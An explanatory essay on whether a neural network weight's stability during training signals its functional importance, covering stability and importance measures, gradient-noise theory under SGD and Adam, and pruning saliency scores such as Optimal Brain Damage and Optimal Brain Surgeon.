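# Is a weight's stability during training evidence of its functional importance?

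## What do "stable" and "important" mean for a single weight?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The network multiplies signals by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Small image classifiers have thousands of weights, and large language models have billions. Training starts from random values and adjusts them step by step until the network does its task well. Some weights change a lot during training and others hardly change. Whether the weights that hardly change are the ones the trained network relies on depends a good deal on what "stable" and "important" mean, and researchers have defined each term in several ways.

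Training needs a measure of failure, and the loss is that measure: a single number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the slope of the loss. For one weight, it is how fast the loss rises when that weight increases and all the others stay put. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of examples, computes the gradient g(t) on that batch, and moves every weight a little way downhill:

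w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Every batch is different, so the gradients are noisy, which makes the path noisy too.

Large language models mostly train with Adam or a close relative. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second before taking a step. As Wilam notes in *Representational drift in a code model* (2026), such a step moves a weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The distance a weight travels is therefore a poor guide to how large its gradients were. Weight decay separately pulls weights towards zero. In AdamW, the common version, every step also multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is a small constant, even if the weight receives no gradient from the data.

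A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. According to Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), the Pythia models, a family of open language models built for studying training, have 142 checkpoints each, one every 1,000 steps. Checkpoints don't record how a weight changes between them. Ablation means setting a weight, or a larger part of the network, to zero or to an average value and measuring what changes.

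### Four example weights

Four invented weights make the definitions easier to compare.

| Weight | Start | End | What happens | Displacement | Late standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | climbs, then holds steady | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | gets no gradient | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | gets no gradient, but weight decay shrinks it | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.80 | climbs, then keeps jittering | 0.78 | 0.10 |

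Released language models contain weights like B and C. A language model stores a row of weights, the input embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never appears in the training text, its row never receives a gradient. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, report that in models with separate input and output embeddings, such a row stays at its starting value without weight decay, like B, and tends to zero with it, like C. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, found 251 such rows in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the model's training data. All but one of the rows had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², roughly what repeated multiplication by (1 − ηλ) predicts for a training run that long.

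So B and C are stable (C once it has finished shrinking), although nothing depends on them as long as their token doesn't appear. When Liu and colleagues continued training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text, which contained some of these neglected tokens, the near-zero rows caused enormous gradients, and about 20% of the training steps lost their updates. A weight is important or unimportant for a particular set of inputs, so a claim about its importance is incomplete unless it specifies those inputs.

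### Five measures of stability

The simplest measure is displacement, the distance between where a weight starts and where it ends, with T the last training step:

displacement = |w(T) − w(0)|

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, used displacement, under the name "movement", as one of several scores for deciding which weights of a small image classifier to keep. Small displacements may be common. *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function* (2020) describes an experiment in which a network's initial weights are marked with a mask in the shape of a letter. The letter is still visible after training because most weights change very little or not at all.

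Displacement does not measure the path a weight took. Conjecture measured how far whole blocks of weights in the Pythia models had moved from initialisation. For one main type of layer, that distance peaked between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, then shrank or levelled off. A single weight could likewise move far from its initial value and then end training close to it.

Late fluctuation looks only at the last part of training and asks how much a weight varies around its own mean:

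late fluctuation = mean of w(t)² − (mean of w(t))²

This is a variance. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the weight. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) collected the same quantity to estimate how unsure a network should be of its answers. This required storing two extra numbers per weight and updating them once per pass through the data.

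A and D tie for the largest displacement, but D's late standard deviation is ten times A's, and its variance is a hundred times A's. By this second measure, A is close to B and C.

Wilam measured one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code that trained at a constant learning rate η of 0.0003. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move a weight about η√D, or 0.0095 for a thousand steps. A typical weight actually moved 0.51 to 0.67 of that distance, or 0.005 to 0.006. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps late in training, it moved only 0.30 of the random-walk distance, or roughly 0.014, because many of the steps cancelled each other. Compared with these measurements, A's jitter of 0.01 is believable and D's 0.10 is very large. However, a weight that moves smoothly from 0.70 to 0.80 during the late window has a standard deviation of 0.029, nearly three times A's, without jittering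 at all.

Settling time is the step after which a weight stays within some tolerance ε of its final value:

settling time = the smallest t such that |w(s) − w(T)| ≤ ε for every s from t to T

When a weight counts as settled depends heavily on the tolerance, ε. With ε = 0.05, A settles once its climb is over, and C counts as settled from the first step. With ε = 0.01, A's ordinary jitter keeps moving it outside the tolerance, while C needs about 40,000 steps to settle (at η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1). Under either tolerance, D settles only when training is nearly over.

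Settling time also has the drawback that nobody can compute it until training has ended. Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Communication-Efficient Federated Learning with Adaptive Parameter Freezing*, needed a live version, because they wanted to stop sending settled weights back and forth between the devices that were training a model together. Their score, "effective perturbation", divides a weight's net movement over a recent window by the total length of its path:

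effective perturbation = |sum of recent updates| / sum of |recent updates|

Chen and colleagues gave each weight a score that is 1 if every update points the same way and close to 0 if the updates cancel. They counted a weight as stable if its score was below 0.01, and *TimelyFreeze* (2026) still uses a version of their method as a baseline. In their test network, a small image classifier, two randomly chosen weights settled after about 200 and 300 passes through the data. Other weights paused between passes 100 and 200 and then started changing again, so a weight that looks settled halfway through training may not be.

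This score gives odd results for the example weights. D swings widely around a fixed mean, so its updates cancel and it counts as stable. C's tiny decay steps all point towards zero, so it gets a score of 1, the least stable possible. B's score is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero.

The fourth measure, sign persistence, throws away everything except whether a weight is positive or negative:

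sign persistence = 1 if w(T) and w(0) have the same sign, otherwise 0

Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, tracked the share of weights in a language model whose sign differed from the one they had at initialisation. It rose early in training but typically stayed well below one half, the share expected if signs were random. They argue that this is because a weight can change sign only by passing close to zero, which most weights rarely do. Because most weights keep their sign, sign persistence is too common to single out a few important ones. A, B and D all keep theirs, and so does C until rounding takes it to exactly zero.

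Fine-tuning change, the last of the five, starts where the others stop. Somebody takes a finished model, trains it further, and compares:

fine-tuning change = |w(after fine-tuning) − w(T)|

The trajectories of A to D can't be used to determine this, because it depends on the new data. B would start moving as soon as the fine-tuning text contained its token. It also depends on when fine-tuning stops, though less so the longer fine-tuning runs. *PRISM* (2026) followed language models through 960 steps of reinforcement learning, and the attention layers of one model had covered 80% of their eventual distance by step 400.

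### Dividing by the weight's size

A movement of 0.05 is large for a weight of 0.02 and small for a weight of 3, so researchers often divide the change by the weight's size. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set out to report fine-tuning change both in absolute terms and as a percentage. The two measures can rank weights in opposite orders. Suppose training stops when C has shrunk to 0.0001. A has moved 0.78 and C about 0.05, so A has moved nearly sixteen times as far in absolute terms. Dividing by final size gives A a score of 0.975 and C a score of 499, about 500 times higher. Dividing by *initial* size puts A ahead again, with a score of 39 to C's 1 or so. "Relative change" is therefore ambiguous unless the report specifies which size it divides by.

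*Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues, 2020) divides the change in the weights by their size at the previous step, summing over all the weights in a layer. The paper assumes that when this ratio stays small for a long time, the weights are nearing an optimum. That may be reasonable for a whole layer, but it fails for the single weights B and C. B's ratio is zero from the first step, yet B is not nearing an optimum, because the loss does not depend on it. C's ratio is ηλ at every step while the learning rate is constant, so by this measure C never slows down, even when its movements are far too small to matter.

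Small percentages can also mislead in the other direction, because a small change in weights may do serious harm. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026) reports an attempt to freeze a model's existing embedding rows by setting their gradients to zero. Weight decay still shrank the rows by about 4% over 8,000 iterations. The training loss looked normal, but the model's English scores fell to near-random levels. Restoring the rows after every step stopped the drift. No matched comparison separated the effect of the drift from that of adding English text, so the drift may not explain the whole drop in scores.

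### Four senses of importance

"Important" is no tidier. The most direct sense is necessity: remove the weight and see how much worse the network gets.

ablation effect = loss with the weight set to zero − loss with the weight intact

For B this is zero on the training data. For A it could be any value, and we can only find out by running the experiment. The result also depends on the metric. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the "super weights" of the language model OLMo-7B, individual weights that earlier work had identified as critical. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a badly damaged model can still give the correct answer the highest probability of the four, even if that probability is low.

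Ablation needs a control, because removing any large enough group of components does some damage. Wilam removed groups of neurons (single units, each with many weights) and counted only the damage beyond what removing a random group of the same size caused. Even with a control, ablation can miss an important weight if another weight does the same job, because removing either one alone may have no measurable effect.

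Sensitivity measures how much a small change to a weight affects the network's performance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests importance by perturbing weights and recording the accuracy lost. Sensitivity and necessity can disagree because ablation sets a weight to zero, which is a large change for a large weight. For example, suppose the loss rises with the square of the distance each of two weights is moved. Moving each by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.005 for the first and 0.00005 for the second, so the first is a hundred times as sensitive. But if the first weight is 0.02 and the second is 0.80, removing them raises the loss by 0.02 and 0.32 respectively, so the second matters sixteen times as much under ablation.

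A gradient of zero is an unreliable sign of insensitivity. B's gradient is zero on every example. Late in training, A's gradient may also be close to zero, but only on average, because some examples push A up and others push it down.

The third sense is credit for past learning, meaning how much of the fall in the loss came from this weight's movements. Credit therefore depends on stability by definition. A weight that never moves gets none, even if it started at exactly the right value and the network would collapse without it. *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods* (2022) compared a credit score, Synaptic Intelligence, with three other scores. It agreed closely with two of them, including the Fisher score, which measures sensitivity. Its correlation with the third, which depends on the signals passing through each weight, ranged from about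 0.6 in the input layers to negative in the output layer. So the choice of definition can change which weights rank as most important, and the size of the change depends on the layer.

The fourth sense of importance is membership in a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as matching a verb to its subject. Circuit membership describes what a weight does, while the other three senses describe how much it matters. Ablating a weight in a circuit can have little effect if another part of the network takes over its job. A weight can also be necessary without belonging to any particular circuit, for example if it keeps the signals in a layer at a workable scale for every task.

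### The question in testable form

Experiments can settle necessity more directly than the other three senses. The basic test is to compute a stability score for each weight in a trained network, ablate the weights one at a time, and check whether the score predicts the damage.

That is not quite enough, because magnitude, the size of the final weight, could explain the whole result. Weight A started near zero, so its displacement (0.78) nearly equals its final size (0.80), and the same is true of any weight that starts small and grows. The 2020 study with the letter-shaped mask found that weights that start large tend to grow larger and keep their sign, which ties a third quantity to magnitude. The link between magnitude and importance also varies. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its importance in a network just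 big enough for its task, and a high correlation once training included a penalty on large weights.

The second half of the test is whether stability adds information about importance once magnitude is known. A and D, for example, have the same final size, displacement and sign history, and differ only in how much they fluctuate at the end of training. Late fluctuation adds information if, over many such pairs, ablating the steadier weight does consistently more damage than ablating the other, and adds none if the damage is about equal. Any such test must also account for B and C, because a score based only on stillness would rank them highest.

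Two existing results bear on the first half of the test, though they concern groups of weights rather than single weights, and neither supports the idea that weights that change little are the important ones. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing a unit generally reduced accuracy more if the distribution of its incoming weights had changed more during training. Wilam compared the rows of weights belonging to neurons that carry a piece of Python grammar with random rows from the same layer, and found that the two kinds moved by the same amount to within 1.4%. That comparison covered one layer of one model, and comparing whole rows could miss differences between the weights within them.

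## Why might training hold an important weight still, or keep it moving?

Training might hold an important weight still because the loss rises steeply when that weight moves, so the gradient pushes it back strongly. A weight that barely affects the loss gets only a weak push and can drift.

Training pulls a weight back more strongly when the weight has a large effect on the loss. But such a weight also gets larger gradients from individual batches, and these differ from batch to batch, which adds random movement. Whether the weight ends up steadier depends on whether the pull or the random movement grows faster as the weight's effect on the loss increases.

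### One weight near its minimum

Suppose that late in training a weight is close to the value that minimises the loss, and that all the other weights stay fixed. Near a minimum the loss is roughly a parabola. Its steepness is the curvature h, the second derivative of the loss. If the weight is a distance x from the minimum, the average gradient is hx. Each batch adds a random error n with mean zero and variance C, so one step of SGD gives

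x(t+1) = x(t) − η(h x(t) + n(t)) = (1 − ηh) x(t) − η n(t)

If the errors are independent from one step to the next, a step turns a variance of V into (1 − ηh)²V + η²C. Eventually V stops changing. Setting the old and new values equal and solving gives

V = ηC / (h(2 − ηh))

V is the weight's late fluctuation if the window is long enough. When ηh is small, V is roughly ηC/(2h). When ηh reaches 2, each step carries the weight as far past the minimum as it was before the step, and the variance grows without limit. SGD therefore can't stay in a valley that is too steep for its learning rate. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (Wu, Wang and Su, 2022) proves a related bound on the curvature of a whole network trained on squared error.

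Many training runs add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) also derived the formula for that case in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, V is about ten times larger for every weight, so the ranking of weights doesn't change.

What does change the ranking is the noise. Take η = 0.01 and compare a weight of curvature 10 with a weight of curvature 1:

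| Noise variance | V at h = 10 | V at h = 1 | The high-curvature weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.00053 | 0.0050 | about ten times steadier |
| C = h | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | about equally steady |
| C = h² | 0.053 | 0.0050 | about ten times less steady |

The simple argument holds only in the first row, where every weight gets the same amount of noise. In general, if C scales as h^γ, then V scales as h^(γ − 1), so V decreases as h increases only if γ is less than 1.

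### How gradient noise depends on curvature

The theory and most of the measurements concern directions rather than single weights. A direction is a way of changing many weights at once in fixed proportions, such as raising one by 0.6 while lowering another by 0.8. Each direction has its own curvature and noise.

In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) compared gradient noise with curvature within individual fully connected layers. The noise scaled as a power γ of the curvature, with γ close to 1 for networks trained on squared error and above 1 for those trained on cross-entropy, the minus-log-probability loss that language models and most classifiers use. They also proved that, near a minimum, γ must lie between 1 and 2 if such a power law fits.

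That range arises because overall curvature is an average over training examples, while the noise follows the average of the *squared* curvatures. Suppose one direction has ten times the curvature of another. If that is because ten times as many examples depend on it, the average square is also ten times as large, and γ is 1. If instead the same examples each depend on it ten times as strongly, the average square is a hundred times as large, and γ is 2.

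So these networks fall between the second and third rows of the table. Under SGD, a steep direction is at best about as steady as a shallow one and may well be less steady, which counts against the simple argument.

Curvature isn't the only thing that sets the noise, though. Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, studied networks without nonlinear functions, which are simple enough to solve on paper. They trained them on random inputs whose correct answers contained random errors. In a single-layer network with at least a hundred times as many examples as inputs, C was proportional to h, so all the weights fluctuated equally. The amount was

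V = η × (variance of the errors in the answers) / (2 × batch size)

This expression contains no curvature. The outputs of a single-layer network don't affect one another, so a weight feeding a predictable output should be steadier than one feeding an unpredictable output, even if the network relies on both. A weight may therefore stay still just because its output is easy to predict.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, found a compatible result for deeper linear networks. In their model, SGD tends toward the solution with the smallest gradient fluctuations. This is also the flattest solution if the errors are equally large in every output, but if they are uneven, SGD can settle at a much sharper one.

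In one extreme case, a linear network with more inputs than training examples can fit every example exactly, including any errors in the data. Gross and colleagues show that the gradient noise then disappears and all the weights stop moving, even the useless ones. Language models are unlikely to reach this point, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

### What happens in trained networks

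In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, Feng and Tu (2020) measured the fluctuations directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons each to recognise handwritten digits. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for ten passes through the data.

Feng and Tu used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to split the movement into 2,500 directions. The first was a steady drift, and the next few dozen accounted for more than 90% of the remaining movement. They then shifted the trained network along each direction and measured F, the width of the region in which the loss stayed below about 2.7 times its starting value. A large F means the valley is flat in that direction.

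Feng and Tu found that the weights moved most in the directions where the loss valley was narrowest. A physicist would instead expect them to move most in the flattest directions, as a marble does in a shallow bowl on a shaking table. The variance was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, where F is the valley's width, a pattern Feng and Tu called the inverse variance-flatness relation. Since the width of a parabola is proportional to one over the square root of its curvature, the variance grew roughly as curvature squared.

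The relation held for several batch sizes and learning rates, for networks trained on small colour photographs, and for other optimisers. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports a similar relation for the noise from dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

In Feng and Tu's own theory, variance scales as F⁻², and so in proportion to curvature, rather than as F⁻⁴. The theory assumes that the pull towards the minimum is too weak to have much effect within the window. Without that pull, the h in the denominator of V drops out, leaving only the noise.

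They also showed that the network depended on the directions in which its weights moved most. When they trained a network to tell 0 from 1 and then to tell 2 from 3, it quickly forgot the first task. Adding a penalty for movement along the 200 directions in which the weights had fluctuated most during the first task let the network learn the second without losing the first. A rival method, which protects individual weights according to their estimated importance, worked best when it protected all 2,500 weights. For this network, movement was a better guide than stillness to what mattered for the first task.

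The steepness of the relation is still in doubt. Kühn and Rosenow argue that principal component analysis exaggerates it. They simulated 12,000 steps of SGD in 2,500 dimensions, with the same curvature and noise in every direction. The true variances were all equal, but the analysis estimated very unequal ones, because with so few steps per dimension it picks out directions that varied a lot by chance.

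They avoided the problem by choosing directions from the curvature of the loss instead of from the movement. In the first layer of LeNet, a small image classifier, this change alone reduced the exponent from 1.54 to 1.02. The table puts the results on one scale, where 0 means variance doesn't depend on curvature and 1 means the two are proportional.

| Source | Network | Exponent of variance in curvature |
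|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tu, measured | digit classifier, 2,500 weights | about 2 |
| Feng and Tu, theory | the same | 1 |
| Kühn and Rosenow | LeNet, the flatter of its 5,000 steepest directions | 1.08 |
| Kühn and Rosenow | ResNet-20, from its 400 steepest directions | 0.82 |
| Gross and colleagues, theory | two-layer linear network, second layer | 1 |
| Gross and colleagues, theory | the same, first layer | no relation |

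Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022) did not find the inverse relation. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, they simulated a similar network and found the highest curvature where the variance was lowest. However, they calculated curvature from the fluctuations and the noise instead of measuring it, using an equation that holds only once the weights have reached their long-run spread. If the weights had not reached that spread, the calculated curvatures would be wrong. Feng and Tu shifted the weights and measured the loss, so their result is more reliable on this point.

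### Noise that cancels itself

The derivation of V assumed independent errors, but most training code violates that assumption because it shuffles the examples and uses each one once before reusing any. If one batch pushes a weight up by more than the average gradient would, the remaining batches in that pass must together push it up by that much less than the average gradient would. Kühn and Rosenow calculated the size of this effect and found it in the recorded gradients of LeNet.

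The effect of the cancelling depends on how long a weight stays displaced after a push. A weight with curvature h returns to its minimum in about 1/(ηh) steps, where η is the learning rate. If the curvature is high, the weight returns within a few steps, long before the opposing pushes arrive, so the cancelling makes little difference. If the curvature is low, the weight is still displaced when they arrive, and they undo much of the movement.

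With M batches per pass and no momentum, the changeover comes at a curvature of about 3/(ηM). Below it, V is no longer ηC/2h but approximately

V = η²CM/6

Again h drops out of the denominator, so the fluctuation depends only on the noise. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 batches per pass, the changeover is at h = 0.3. If C = h, a weight of curvature 0.01 would have a variance of 0.005 under independent noise. With the cancelling, its variance is about 0.00017, some thirty times smaller.

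In LeNet, only 35 of roughly 137,000 directions were steep enough to escape this effect. So in a network trained for many passes, the weights can fluctuate very little along shallow directions even though the loss barely constrains them there. When Kühn and Rosenow instead drew each batch at random from the whole training set, the cancelling disappeared, and directions over a much wider range of curvatures fluctuated equally. The effect is probably weaker in language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

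### Short windows

Even in that check, the weights appeared to vary too little along the very flattest directions. This was because Kühn and Rosenow recorded only 20,000 steps, too few for the weights to reach their full spread in those directions.

This error can be large. Over a window of T steps that is much shorter than 1/(ηh), the pull towards the minimum has almost no effect, so the weight follows a random walk and its variance around its own mean is about η²CT/6. With η = 0.01, independent noise and C = h again, a weight of curvature 10 and one of curvature 0.001 both have a long-run variance of about 0.005. But the second weight needs 100,000 steps to return to its minimum, and its measured variance over a window of 1,000 steps is only 0.000017. It appears about three hundred times steadier than the first because it has barely started to move.

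Steady drift is just as easy to miss. A weight that moves by 0.00001 per step covers 0.01 in 1,000 steps, which gives a standard deviation of 0.003, less than the jitter of weight A in the first section. Over 100,000 steps the same weight would move 1.0, further than A's whole climb. Feng and Tu's network drifted like this along its first direction, and Kühn and Rosenow had to subtract an average drift before they could measure anything else.

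A longer window helps tell these cases apart. If the window doubles, the variance of a weight held at its minimum stays the same, that of a random walk roughly doubles, and that of a steady drift quadruples. This works only if the learning rate is constant. V is proportional to η, so a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of training makes every weight look steadier.

### Adam reverses part of the result

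All of this concerns SGD. Adam, leaving momentum aside, divides each gradient by the square root of its average square. Near a minimum the gradient of a single batch is nearly all noise, so that average square is close to C. A step becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − (η/√C)(h x(t) + n(t))

This is the SGD step with a learning rate of η/√C in place of η. Putting that into the formula for V gives

V ≈ η√C / 2h

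Adam takes smaller steps for weights with noisier gradients, so a weight's variance now depends only on the square root of the noise C. With C = 1, the high-curvature weight is still about ten times steadier than the other. With C = h, it is about three times steadier (a variance of 0.0016 against 0.0050), whereas under SGD the two were equal. With C = h², the two are equal, whereas under SGD the high-curvature weight was ten times less steady.

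If γ also lies between 1 and 2 here, Adam should make high-curvature weights somewhat steadier than others, or equally steady, whereas SGD makes them less steady. Depending on the optimiser, the same statistic could therefore be associated with either important or unimportant weights. However, Zhang and colleagues' range for γ comes from directions within layers, and Adam rescales each weight separately, so applying the range to Adam is a guess.

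There is also evidence against the guess, because Feng and Tu report that their inverse relation held with Adam too. That may reflect the exaggeration that Kühn and Rosenow described, or the difference between directions and single weights. The derivation may also leave out something important.

Under Adam, each step is about η long whatever the curvature or the noise. Over a short window, all regularly used weights therefore move about the same distance, and fluctuation late in training carries almost no information. This could explain why Wilam found that rows of weights carrying a piece of Python grammar moved almost exactly as far as random rows. Curvature has a visible effect only if the window is longer than the time a weight takes to return to its minimum, which is about √C/(ηh) steps.

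### Weight decay and unused weights

If a weight gets no gradient, such as B or C in the first section, its curvature and noise are both zero, so the formula for V gives zero divided by zero. That makes sense in a way, because the data don't determine where the weight should be.

Weight decay pulls an unused weight toward zero. At the settings used earlier for weight C (η = 0.0004 and λ = 0.1), AdamW halves the weight about every 17,300 steps. An older form of weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Combined with Adam, this shrinks unused weights much faster, because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by its own typical size. Each step is then nearly η however small λ is, so a weight of 0.05 gets close to zero within a few hundred steps.

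Decay also affects the weights that the network does use. Suppose the data alone would place a weight at w*. Under SGD, the pull of the data and the pull of the decay balance at

w = w* × h / (h + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a weight of curvature 10 keeps 99% of its value, one of curvature 0.1 keeps half, and one of curvature 0.001 keeps 1%. (Under AdamW, λ√C replaces λ.) After long enough training, a weight that holds steady well away from zero must be getting a steady gradient from the data that offsets decay, while a weight can hold steady at zero without one. This is a good reason to look at stability and magnitude together, except for weights that are exempt from decay or runs too short for decay to have much effect.

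A weight that is used only for rare examples can also stay still for a long time and then jump. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, in which the newest squared gradient typically has a coefficient of 0.001. If a weight has had no gradient for a very long time, this average is close to zero, and without momentum the next gradient moves the weight by 1/√0.001, or about 32, times the learning rate.

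### From directions back to single weights

Most of these results concern directions in weight space, and a single weight contributes to many of them. If the movements along different directions are uncorrelated, the variance of one weight is an average of the variances along all the directions, with each direction weighted by the square of its component along that weight.

A weight's curvature is an average over directions, so it can hide large differences between them. Two weights might have a steep direction (curvature h = 10), in which both rise together, and a shallow one (h = 1), in which one rises as the other falls. If each weight has an equal share in both directions, each has a curvature of 5.5 and the two fluctuate equally, even though the directions' curvatures differ tenfold. In Feng and Tu's network, where a few dozen directions contained most of the movement, a weight's fluctuation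 late in training mainly reflects its share in those directions.

A network also needs some of its less steep directions. Kühn and Rosenow removed directions from the trained LeNet, starting with the steepest. Removing the top 35 reduced its accuracy on new images from 63% to 54%, and removing the top 5,000 reduced it to 44%. Accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, only after they removed about 7,000. They suggest that this late drop came from removing directions in which the weights were unusually far from zero. The saliency scores in the next section therefore combine curvature with size.

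Two equally important weights can fluctuate by different amounts, even in the smallest two-layer network, which multiplies its input by a first weight of, say, 0.5 and then by a second weight of 2. Setting either weight to zero makes the output zero, so the two are equally necessary. But the loss depends only on their product, and changing the first weight changes the product four times as much as changing the second by the same amount. Under SGD, each noisy batch therefore moves the first weight four times as far, and its variance is sixteen times as large. Gross and colleagues trace the inverse relation in their two-layer network to this kind of coupling between layers. Under Adam, both weights would take steps of about the same size and fluctuate about equally.

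## What do magnitude, gradient, Fisher and pruning scores measure?

Measuring the damage from ablating each weight separately takes one pass over the data per weight, so a model with a billion weights needs about a billion passes. Researchers who prune networks, removing the least useful weights, have therefore looked for ways to estimate this damage with less computation. The scores in this section use one saved copy of the model and no record of how its weights moved during training.

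Most of these scores come from the same approximation of the loss, but they differ in which terms are kept and what is assumed about the rest.

### The loss after removing one weight

Near the current weights, a Taylor expansion approximates the loss using its slopes and curvatures. If each weight w_i changes by an amount δ_i, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ii δ_i² + ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j (the last sum over pairs i ≠ j)

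Here g_i is the average gradient for weight i and h_ii is its curvature. The cross term h_ij is how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The table of all the h values is called the Hessian matrix. Removing a single weight means changing it by −w and leaving the others alone, so the sums shrink to

ΔL ≈ −g w + ½ h w²

This is an estimate of the ablation effect defined in the first section.

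In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) used only the slope of the loss. They multiplied each weight w by a variable c, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is removed, and measured how fast the loss changes as c decreases from 1. This slope equals the weight times its gradient, w × g (*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, 2022, gives the derivation). Their score is the absolute value of w × g, because they wanted to keep connections with a large effect in either direction. One forward and one backward pass gives the score for every weight, and a single batch of 100 or 128 labelled images was enough. They computed the scores before training, when the average gradients are still large.

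In a trained network, the gradient is a poor guide to how removing a weight changes the loss. Suppose weight A ends at 0.80 with a curvature of 4, and jitter has left it 0.01 above its best value. Its gradient is then 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and by the first term alone, removing A would lower the loss by 0.032. The curvature term adds 1.28, so the loss rises by about 1.25 if the parabola holds that far out. The gradient alone therefore gives the wrong direction and underestimates the size of the change by a factor of 39.

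### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, kept the curvature instead. They assumed that training had converged, so that g is zero, and that the loss is close to a parabola. They also ignored the cross terms, which means that removing several weights costs the sum of what each costs alone. What remains is

saliency = ½ h w²

They computed the curvatures with a backward pass much like the one for gradients, at about the same cost.

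Their test network had 2,578 weights and read handwritten digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights first. Deleting at random did so much damage that the results wouldn't fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the true loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the network. After that it underestimated the loss, partly because the cross terms had grown and partly because the remaining weights were larger, and a parabola is a worse approximation over a longer distance. The score is therefore most reliable for small weights and least reliable for very large ones, where it extrapolates far from the single point at which it was measured.

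Le Cun and colleagues also plotted the saliencies of an earlier network with 10,000 weights and found that they could remove a whole layer. Removing it raised the squared error tenfold on the training images and by half on new ones, yet the network misclassified slightly *fewer* new digits, so the damage again depends on the metric.

### Letting the other weights compensate

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, restored the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, removes a weight and adjusts all the others at the same moment to keep the loss as low as possible. With H⁻¹ for the inverse of the Hessian matrix, the cost of removing weight q is

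saliency = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

where [H⁻¹]_qq is the inverse's diagonal entry for that weight. If there are no cross terms, this equals ½ h w². Otherwise it is never larger and may be much smaller. Suppose A has a partner with the same curvature of 4, and the cross term between them is 3.8, because the two do nearly the same job. Optimal Brain Damage still gives A a score of 1.28. Under Optimal Brain Surgeon, the partner rises by 0.76 to take over A's work, and the cost is only 0.125.

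Ablation zeroes A and leaves the other weights unchanged, so 1.28 is the better estimate of what the trained network loses. The 0.125 estimates what it would lose after the other weights are adjusted to compensate, which is more useful for shrinking a network than for finding out which weights the current one uses.

The cross terms can change which weight a method deletes. Hassibi and Stork trained a network with nine weights on XOR, the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each picked a different weight to delete. After either of the first two deletions, no further training could bring the error back to zero. After Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted its weight and adjusted the others, the error was zero without further training. From other random starts, the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, while Optimal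 Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three small logic benchmarks, it produced networks with 14, 15 and 4 weights that matched the accuracy of networks with 58, 39 and 39.

The drawback is that using the Hessian takes a lot of computation, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. That is about 6.5 million entries for the digit network of Le Cun and colleagues and 10¹⁸ for a model with a billion weights. Hassibi and Stork build the inverse in one pass through the data, but each example requires work proportional to the number of entries, which is impractical for a language model without further approximations.

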